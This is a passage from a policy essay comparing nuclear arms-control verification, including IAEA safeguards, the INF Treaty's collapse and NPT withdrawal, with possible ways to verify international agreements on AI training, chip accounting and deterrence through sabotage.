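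The agency did better in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its laboratory and sent the dust for analysis. About 5 percent of one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium within a year, and about 13 percent within three. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples had several different ages, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once. The agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected that waste from the separation was hidden. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

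These two cases led to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mines and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought one into force. The wider duty to report led South Korea to admit in 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium four years earlier.

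The IAEA now also supplements its inspectors' work with other information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare what each state reports, what inspectors find, and what other sources contain. A database collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand.

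Outsiders have still exposed several of the most important secret programmes. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, American and British intelligence uncovered Libya's programme, and Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007 before the IAEA knew of it. None of the three countries had the Additional Protocol in force at the time, so these failures are stronger evidence against the older inspection system than against the newer one. But a government with something to hide can decline the protocol, as Syria has done, and the agency's good record elsewhere may partly reflect which states accepted the protocol.

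### Three inspections or seven

No inspection system finds everything, so governments have to decide how much checking is enough. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect most underground explosions but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. It had once asked for about 20 visits a year but had come down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and said his colleagues suspected the inspectors would be spies. The two governments settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

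The value of three or seven visits depended on how many suspicious tremors there were. If one secret test lay among ten tremors, three visits would give a 30 percent chance of finding it and seven a 70 percent chance. Among 100 tremors, the chances would fall to 3 and 7 percent. Better seismometers, by leaving fewer suspicious tremors, could therefore have mattered more than four extra visits. Seismologists also could not determine what chance of getting caught would deter Soviet leaders, or how much harm one undetected test would do.

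The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that "adequate" verification is a political choice, because people who expect a treaty to make their country safer will accept more doubt about compliance than people who dislike the treaty anyway. An opponent can always find an evasion that inspectors would miss and ask for another inspection, which looks prudent even if no answer could satisfy them. Supporters are tempted to declare that whatever the other side will accept is enough.

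By the 1980s, the standard American officials commonly used was whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. This is a more sensible test than catching every violation, and opening eight canisters a year could help meet it. But officials can still disagree about which violations are significant.

### Access that gives secrets away

Khrushchev's worry about spies is central to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), in which Coe and Vaynman ask why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree to spend less. They answer that an agreement needs enough access to prove compliance, but the same access can show a rival where and how to attack. Two states can agree only if the access needed to reassure the rival is no more than the inspected state can safely allow. Often it is more, so both keep arming although both would prefer to stop.

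Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had particular reason to worry because the officers who guarded Saddam Hussein's secret weapons files also guarded Saddam, so inspectors looking for the files could learn how to find him. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspectors' operation to eavesdrop on his security services.

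The rules at Votkinsk reduced *a*. The Americans could watch the gate to confirm that no SS-20s were leaving, but this did not show them how the Soviet Union built SS-25s. Britain and Norway tried a similar idea on warheads from 2007. They built a detector that measured the radiation from a closed container and showed only a green or a red light, so an inspector could confirm the presence of a weapon without seeing its design. In their exercises, a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. The hard part was getting both sides to trust the detector, since the host feared that it might record too much and the inspector feared that the host had rigged it.

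Daley argues that for AI the trade-off described by Coe and Vaynman and the political dispute described by Gallagher reinforce each other. Since civil and military uses of AI look alike, inspectors need close access. If a government refuses that access to protect its secrets, inspectors have weaker evidence, which gives opponents of the treaty a good reason to demand more access. In 1963 the two sides could haggle over the number of visits, but with AI they would also have to negotiate whether inspectors may see a log, a sample of the data or the model itself.

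A model's weights are also an unusual kind of secret, because an inspector who copied them would have the model itself. An American who measured an SS-25 at Votkinsk did not gain a missile by doing so.

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun writes from a Chinese perspective that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and that distrust over verification makes talks harder. Sun still thinks both governments have a strong incentive to cooperate as far as they can.

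### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

In their plan to prevent superintelligence, Scher and colleagues would verify limits on training by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. The available methods provide different kinds of information.

| Method | What it could show | What it would miss | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips a declared site has | Undeclared chips, and what any chip is doing | The size of a company's or army's computing power |
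| Site visit | Whether the inventory, power supply and cabling match the declaration | The content of the work | Layout and security |
| Network monitoring | Whether many chips are working on one job | The purpose of the job | The data, if the device can read it |
| Rerunning samples of past work | Whether a recorded job took place as declared | Work that nobody recorded | Weights and data, unless the checking machine is sealed |
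| Cryptographic proof | That a hidden model did a stated calculation | Work on other chips | Very little |

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. As calculated earlier, about 290 H100s could exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. If a developer removed that many from a declared stock of 100,000, an inspector checking 1,000 randomly chosen serial numbers would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing. The check would not detect 290 chips that the developer had bought secretly, just as Iraq's accounts did not show the uranium it had never declared. To detect such purchases, a registry would have to track chips from the factory.

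Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI and rated an inventory of data-centre hardware as having low feasibility for now. The obstacle is political, because companies would have to report to an authority that does not exist. A public database of news, patents, chip shipments and model releases scored high because researchers could build one without anybody's permission. The database would help people notice a new data centre, but a careful government could keep one out of the news, as Syria did with its reactor.

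Network monitoring could help identify training by using a device on the cables to measure the volume of traffic between groups of chips, without reading its content. In training, thousands of chips must keep exchanging results so that they all work from the same updated weights, whereas answering a customer's question usually takes only the few chips that hold one copy of the model. This difference is becoming a less reliable sign of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from those that score well, so much of the work looks like answering customers. The methods for training at scattered sites also reduce traffic, since slow connections force developers to exchange results less often.

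Inspectors can check what the chips did by asking the developer to keep a tamper-evident record. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training. The developer would keep enough information to explain how it reached each snapshot. Inspectors would pick chips at random, retrieve their snapshots, and rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the explanation holds. If the explanation were false for a tenth of the stretches, rerunning 30 chosen at random would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false stretch.

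Inspectors could then use the records to account for computing time as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, and inspectors can account for 70 percent of the computing those chips could have done in 100 days. The other 30 percent is about 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train a model at California's threshold. The owner might truthfully say that the chips were idle or waiting for data, as chips often are. Even if inspectors could account for 99 percent, the remaining 1 percent would be 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times MIRI's limit. A low cap therefore requires much more exact accounts than a high one, and inspectors would need power meters or network devices to confirm that idle chips really were idle.

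### Tests of the methods

Researchers have tested several parts of such a system, mostly on small models and without a state trying to defeat them.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location, partly from how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method needs no access to what the chip is computing, yet even this much disclosure has caused alarm. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed compulsory tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

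Other tests check whether a declared model produced a given answer, which would help an inspector check a claim that a data centre is serving customers. This is difficult because rounding can make the same model give slightly different results on two runs. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in *DiFR* (2025), had a trusted copy of the model repeat the calculation with the same random choices, then compared the word fragments. With 300 fragments, their test could distinguish almost perfectly between honest output and output from a cheaper version of the model with its weights rounded to four bits. When the provider also supplied a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, the test needed only two fragments.

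*TOPLOC* (2025), a paper from Prime Intellect, reports that a related method caught every change of model, prompt or precision in tests, with no false alarms, and needed only 258 bytes of evidence for every 32 tokens. The company used the method that year while training a model with 32 billion weights, to check answers from volunteers' machines. The volunteers were strangers it had no reason to trust, which makes this a better test than most. But they were doing the company's own work with a model it had given them, whereas a treaty inspector would want to check a model that its owner refuses to hand over.

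The owner could put the trusted copy in a sealed machine inside its own data centre, so that the inspector would see only whether the answers matched. Somebody would then have to make sure the machine did not leak. Roy Rinberg and colleagues studied a version of this problem in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), in which an attacker hides pieces of a model's weights in its ordinary answers. On a model with 30 billion weights, their detector cut the amount an attacker could smuggle out by more than 99.5 percent, so stealing the model would take at least 200 times as long. It raised a false alarm 0.01 percent of the time. If that rate applied to each word fragment, a service producing a billion fragments a day would set off 100,000 false alarms daily. Inspectors would then face Halsted's problem on a much larger scale, because they would have to decide which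 alarms justified a closer look.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a trusted copy. The owner publishes a short proof that a particular hidden model produced an answer, and anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues proved a calculation by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. That may be fast enough for occasional checks on a finished model, but it is far too slow for training. A training run on 20 trillion fragments of text covers ten billion passages of 2,000 fragments each. At 15 minutes a passage, 100,000 chips would need almost three years to prove that a model of this size had processed them all, and training requires further calculations after each passage.

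Many proposals would instead have the chip sign a statement about what software it is running. *TEE.fail*, a study published in October 2025, shows the danger of relying on this alone. The researchers attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign such statements. They could also use forged statements to undermine the equivalent protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Makers of these features often don't promise to prevent attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. Under a treaty, the data centre's owner would have that access and would also be the party whose compliance was in doubt.

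### What has followed the 2023 study

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification concluded that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI development would be no harder than problems governments had already managed in nuclear arms control. One preparation was to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what their owners were doing. The other was to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with legal powers and routine access that governments could extend quickly if they became more worried.

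The technical work has advanced since then, as the tests show, but Baker was still cautious two years later. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If a state defeats one layer, another may still detect the violation, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. But their plan lets existing AI services continue, so it depends on checking what running chips are doing. Today's technology could be sufficient for a near-total halt, since an inspector can tell fairly easily that a building full of chips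 has no power.

The layers that rely on people may be the most useful in the short term, because a large training run is difficult to hide from satellites but impossible to hide from the engineers who carry it out. A treaty could protect people who report violations and let inspectors interview staff in private. This would work less well in a country where the police can threaten an engineer's family, and the United States would probably doubt interviews in China that revealed no violations.

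Governments have barely begun the other preparation, an early system for inspecting one another. Companies' promises to admit outside evaluators could make such access routine inside the United States. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing has no means of verification, as War on the Rocks notes, so it gives neither government practice in inspecting the other.

An AI treaty would also have to settle who supplies the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that states inspected each other directly in 95 percent of the two-party cases. Treaties with many members used an international body's inspectors about 47 percent of the time. International bodies were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. For a treaty with many members, the paper recommends a new agency that would continuously monitor electricity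 use, chip exports and cloud computing. The agency would send inspectors automatically when readings were unusual, because states have often been unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

The idea would spare governments an awkward decision, but someone would still have to choose how unusual a reading must be, which would reopen the dispute between three inspections and seven. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult, because those at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An American–Chinese treaty could avoid creating an agency by following the INF model, with each government paying its own inspectors.

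American and Chinese experts who advise on the official talks have recently concentrated on rules that need less access. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, presents views of acceptable military uses from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different degrees of automation.

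A hotline is easy to check, because each side can call the other and see whether anyone answers. Human control is much harder to check, because even an inspector in the command centre who saw an officer press a button might not be able to tell whether the officer had made the decision or simply approved the machine's recommendation.

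## Cheating, withdrawal and the time a violation needs to pay

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. After that, the United States and Russia had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to detect a banned missile. According to the United States, Russia began secretly developing one within a few years. The dispute over that missile ended the treaty in August 2019.

### The 9M729

The missile was the 9M729, a cruise missile that Russia launches from trucks. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had hidden the missile's purpose, in a statement published as ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)*. Russia used an exception in the treaty that let a country test a long-range cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on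 ships or aircraft. It first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range one. Together, the tests showed Russia that it had a mobile missile with a banned range.

The table gives the American chronology.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
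| Russia begins development | Probably by the mid-2000s |
| Russia begins flight tests | Late 2000s |
| United States complains privately | 2013 |
| United States accuses Russia publicly | 2014 |
| Russia completes the tests | By 2015 |
| United States says Russia is deploying the missile | 2017 |
| United States leaves the treaty | August 2019 |

Russia denied the charge throughout and kept asking for details, which Coats took as an attempt to learn how the United States had found out. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Christopher Ford gave the missile's Russian name in a speech in November 2017. Russia admitted that the missile existed only after that speech. It still insisted that the range was legal, and in January 2019 it showed foreign officers a launcher and canister and gave the range as 480 km.

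The treaty's Special Verification Commission, which handled such disputes, met over the 9M729 in November 2016 but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. It had no agreed procedure for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to check a particular suspicion. Darya Dolzikova argues in RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* that such a visit in the first year of the dispute might have settled the matter quietly. That may be too hopeful, because inspectors could have estimated the range from the size of the fuel tank only if Russia had shown them the right missile, and Dolzikova accepts that Russia might have hidden the evidence or refused the visit. Even a refusal in 2013 would have given NATO governments some evidence about the missile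 four years before it was deployed.

Russia also accused the United States of three violations. Stanford FSI's *RIP INF* dismisses two of them but finds that the other, about the American missile-defence site in Romania, "may have some merit". The site uses a land version of the Mk-41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on land. The test didn't prove that the Romanian site could fire Tomahawks, but it made Russia's accusation harder to dismiss.

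### The country the treaty did not bind

China never joined the INF Treaty, and most of its missiles would have violated it. John Bolton proposed leaving the treaty for that reason in 2011, long before the United States accused Russia of violating it. He became Trump's national security adviser in April 2018, and Trump announced the withdrawal that October. Trump told reporters that his reasons included China and Russia, according to Hellman (2018).

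The military case was weaker than this suggests. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Counterproductive Decision to "Terminate" the INF Treaty* (2018) quotes General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, who told Congress in 2017 that aircraft and ships could already threaten the same Chinese targets. But the day after the withdrawal, Defence Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted ground-launched missiles in Asia fairly soon.

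Neither China's missiles nor Russia's cheating alone explains why the United States left the INF Treaty. Barack Obama's government faced much the same Chinese missiles and stayed in. Leaving could not bring Russia back into compliance, and it freed Russia to deploy its banned missiles openly. Most likely Washington wanted to leave because of China and used Russia's violation as a respectable justification.

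Russian leaders had a similar grievance. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* records that their defence minister sounded out Washington in 2005 about leaving the treaty. In 2007 the two governments jointly proposed at the United Nations that other countries join the ban, but neither put much effort into it. A treaty between two countries becomes less valuable to both as others build what it forbids, and the INF Treaty had no means of adding members.

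### Missiles since the treaty

After the INF Treaty ended, Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy the missiles it had banned in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed 9M729s. Russia dropped the promise on 4 August 2025. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) attributes the decision to American deployments, especially of Typhon, a mobile launcher for Tomahawks that the US Army had taken to the Philippines and Australia.

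Russia has since moved faster than the United States in Europe. At the end of December 2025 it published a video of its new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, in the forests of Belarus. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) puts the missile's range at around 3,500 km with several warheads. In September 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence chief said a whole Oreshnik brigade was in Belarus (*Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*, The Kyiv Independent). Russia has fired the missile at Ukraine three times, without nuclear warheads.

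Russia has also fired the 9M729 dozens of times. The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* reports that outside specialists identified the missile's debris from photographs. Ukrainian prosecutors say that one missile flew more than 1,200 km in October 2025. The photographs cannot confirm the distance, and Ukraine is not neutral, but if the figure is right, the 480 km range Russia claimed was less than half the true one.

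The United States had planned to station Tomahawk missiles in Germany. Politico called that plan effectively dead in May 2026, when Trump ordered about 5,000 troops out of the country, according to Gazeta.ru's *«Ситуация обострилась». Трамп может лишить Германию обещанных Байденом ракет Tomahawk* (2026). Germany decided in July to buy its own Tomahawks. The first may not arrive until 2031, according to Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026). Critics of the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty had warned in 2018 that Russia might be the only country to benefit. They have been largely right so far in Europe, but the United States can now deploy missiles in Asia that the treaty banned.

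### Leaving the NPT

A state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. It alone decides whether those events justify leaving. If the Council tries to impose sanctions in response, any permanent member can veto them.

North Korea is the only state to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice that June, one day before its withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993.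 It then separated plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that the inspectors had been monitoring, and tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

The Security Council took more than three years to impose any sanctions after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and the treaty's members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid. In 2009 the Council affirmed that a state that leaves remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, and encouraged suppliers to demand their nuclear equipment back. These measures may not deter a state that is willing to expel inspectors.

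Iran is still a member, but inspectors can see little of its nuclear program. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again in 2026. In September 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had verified nothing on the ground for more than six months and had lost track of the uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Infobae's *El régimen de Irán acelera un proyecto en el Parlamento para abandonar* (2026). The agency had estimated that stock at about 440 kg when the first strikes began. That amount would contain some 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

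The same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in two decades. Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, reports in *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* that 23 members voted in favour, with Russia, China and Niger against. Iranian legislators responded with a bill to leave the NPT. In a statement summarised in Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, 130 of them complained that accepting the fullest supervision had brought no security and had helped enemies to pick targets. This is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it can drive a government out of a treaty whether or not inspectors passed on any secrets.

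In late November Iran's foreign ministry said the government had not decided to leave the treaty and would keep its obligations as long as it was a member. The chairman of parliament's security committee said his colleagues could pass the withdrawal bill quickly once the leadership chose to leave. Profil's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* notes that the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, makes the final decision. Some Iranian politicians oppose leaving. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) cites one who warned that it would look like a move towards the bomb and let other countries act against Iran. Formal notice would give those countries three months' warning, which they don't get if a member stays in the treaty but keeps inspectors out.

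### Why detection has to come early

Breakout is a rapid move from apparent compliance to holding the forbidden capability. The governments that made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months. They chose a year to leave time for somebody to notice the attempt, persuade others and act.

The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk shows how much it helps the other side when a violation takes years to complete. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was deep in Siberia. The United States spotted it by satellite in 1983, years before it could operate. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down, and the treaty stayed in force.

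A simple model from game theory makes the point about time more exact. Two rivals have promised to hold back, and in every period, say a year, each chooses whether to keep the promise. The model has five quantities:

- R is what each rival gains per period while both hold back.
- T is what a cheater gains per period while nobody has noticed.
- P is what each gains per period once both race openly.
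- d is the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1.
- k is the number of periods before the other side detects the cheating. After that, both race for good.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Keeping the promise for ever is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

while cheating is worth

T(1 − dᵏ) / (1 − d) + dᵏP / (1 − d)

The first term is the cheater's gain before detection, and the second is what it gets from the open race. Keeping the promise is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP, which rearranges to

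dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 30. Cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays hidden for six periods and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven, so a government would cheat only if it expected the cheating to stay hidden for at least seven periods. The table shows what happens as the prize for cheating grows and the other numbers stay the same.

| T | (T − R) / (T − P) | Longest delay at which restraint holds |
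|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2 periods |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1 period |
| 22 | 0.90 (just above d) | None |

With T = 22, a side does better by cheating even if it expects to be detected after one period. Better inspection can no longer preserve the agreement, so the two sides would have to make cheating less valuable or restraint more valuable.

Russia probably gained only modestly from the 9M729 because it already had similar missiles on ships. But roughly ten years passed between the first tests and the American withdrawal. The United States needed only about half of that time to detect the violation, and spent the rest complaining privately and publicly and hesitating over what to do. For a government considering whether to cheat, k includes the whole period from first test to withdrawal.

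The model has no false alarms or ambiguous evidence, and it treats each government as a single decision-maker that knows all the numbers. Its only punishment is a permanent race, whereas real governments can impose sanctions, suspend part of a treaty or forgive a violation that the other side reverses, as the United States did with Krasnoyarsk. It also counts the cheater's gains but not the victim's losses, which may matter more to whether anyone signs. The most serious simplification for AI is the assumption that the cheater loses its whole advantage on the day of detection.

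### If the lead lasts

Suppose the cheater's head start gives it L instead of P in every period after detection. The condition becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − L). With T = 5, R = 3 and d = 0.9, raising L from 1 to 2 cuts the longest safe delay from six periods to three, and raising it to 2.5 cuts the delay to two. Once L reaches 3, the cheater does at least as well in the open race as under the treaty, so even immediate detection would not deter it.

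How long an AI lead lasts therefore matters more here than how good the monitoring is. Daley thinks the United States and China might accept advance warning of each other's training runs if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead can become permanent, he writes, the leader has no incentive to take part. Recent experience mostly suggests a low L, since followers have caught up with each generation of models by distilling, stealing or rediscovering what the leaders did. Recursive self-improvement could raise L, because a developer whose models speed up its research would pull further ahead each month. Nobody has shown that the leader would gain ground faster than followers could catch up, but governments could fear this without proof.

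Training is also quick by the standards of arms control. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example took about five weeks to train on 100,000 chips. If inspectors came every 30 days and recognised the forbidden run on their first visit after it began, other governments would have between 5 and 35 days to stop it. By comparison, the United States took six years to go from complaining privately about Russia's 9M729 missile to leaving the INF Treaty.

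Copying the finished model takes even less time. At two bytes per weight, it fills two terabytes, which a standard high-speed connection of ten gigabits per second could send to another site in about 27 minutes. Daley says that a regime that discovers the training run only after the model has been copied gives its members "information, not a warning". He wants evidence from the chips during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance, such as tighter inspection or loss of market access.

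There is some delay between training a model and gaining much from it, because a government must first fit it into its weapons, intelligence services or laboratories. Running a great many copies also takes chips that inspectors may be able to find. The length of the delay depends on what the model can do unaided. A better planning tool for logistics officers might take years to matter, while many capable hacking agents could be useful the same day.

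A violation discovered late is also harder to repair in AI than it was with missiles. Under the INF Treaty, a country burned or crushed its missiles in front of foreign officers, and to replace them it would have needed a factory, which inspectors could watch. Russia could have returned to compliance in 2014 by destroying its 9M729s the same way. A developer can delete an AI model's weights in front of an inspector, but the inspector can confirm only that one copy is gone. Even an honest developer might be unable to prove that no other copies remain, and a rival would then have to assume that the AI still existed. The theoretical model's harsh rule of racing permanently may therefore describe AI better than it describes missiles.

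Governments can partly get around this by destroying hardware. Inspectors can watch someone shred 100,000 chips, and without enough chips a hidden copy of the model can do little and its owner can't easily train a successor. But this is a heavy penalty for what might have been one company's mistake, and a few servers could still run the forbidden model on a small scale.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

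In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer a different way to discourage a breakout. They expect that a state will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds, and that a rival who knows this will hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

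The threat escalates in steps. A state would first spy on the rival's laboratories. It could then have hackers or insiders covertly spoil a training run, launch cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities. They regard MAIM as a description of the situation great powers are already in, since no treaty gives it force. In the model, sabotage shortens the time a cheater receives T and leaves it with less than P afterwards.

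Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that governments watching chips, electricity and buildings could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or attack a harmless project by mistake. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Its supporters can reply that a leading project employs thousands of people and guards its secrets badly, so foreign intelligence services should usually have a fair idea of what it is doing. That is plausible today, but improving security against theft to the level that Belfield and O'Keefe want would make it less so, and would therefore weaken this deterrent.

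David Abecassis of MIRI is more sympathetic. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that deterrence needs a red line that both sides can see and that leaves time to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line at AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, which Abecassis thinks is too late and too hard to observe. Defenders of MAIM reply that the red lines in nuclear deterrence were also vague, and that governments clarified them through crises and talks. But the superpowers had decades to do this, and some of the crises nearly went wrong.

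In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question how well the threat of sabotage would deter. A nuclear power can be almost certain that its missiles would devastate the other side, while sabotage might delay an AI project by only a few months. A defender of the threat can answer that a state able to sabotage a project once could do it again, and that even a delay of a few months might bring the rival to negotiate. Covert sabotage has a further weakness as a deterrent, because training runs also fail for innocent reasons and a developer who blames a software bug will not be deterred.

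RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr worry more about escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), they object that MAD threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, possibly on the soil of a nuclear power. The reply is that most of the ladder consists of quieter measures, and that a frightened government would consider an attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. This is probably true, but it supports preparing for sabotage more than relying on it.

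Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage can make a programme harder to monitor. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the raid turned a hesitant programme into a determined and secret one. After the strikes on Iran destroyed buildings that inspectors knew well, the IAEA could no longer say where the most highly enriched uranium was, even though the stock weighs nearly half a tonne. A state that bombed a data centre could be even less sure of what it had destroyed, because the model weights could have been copied elsewhere in the half-hour before the strike.

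## A general-purpose technology in private hands

Many specialists think an AI treaty should not start from nuclear history, because AI is a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses, like electricity or computing. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, the economists who popularized the term in the 1990s, wrote that such technologies also keep improving for a long time and lead to inventions in the industries that use them. Electric motors, for example, let factory owners put each machine where the work needed it, instead of lining them all up along a steam engine's drive shaft.

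In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI is not a weapon of any kind, and that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical ideas. They and other critics of the nuclear analogy make five separate claims:

- Nobody can divide AI's uses into civil and military ones.
- AI is so valuable that few countries could afford to do without it.
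- Companies build it, not governments.
- Anyone can copy software.
- No event like the bombing of Hiroshima has made the danger plain.

Refuting one of these claims leaves the others standing, and they do not all count against the same kind of treaty.

### Peaceful explosions and India's test

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military uses, which AI lacks. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and they say neither process has a peaceful purpose. That claim is too strong, because France extracts plutonium to make new reactor fuel, and Japan built its Rokkasho plant to do the same.

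The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that governments settled the line through long political, legal and technical negotiation, and that physics never determined it. In her view, most crises over the spread of the bomb were disputes about where the line lay.

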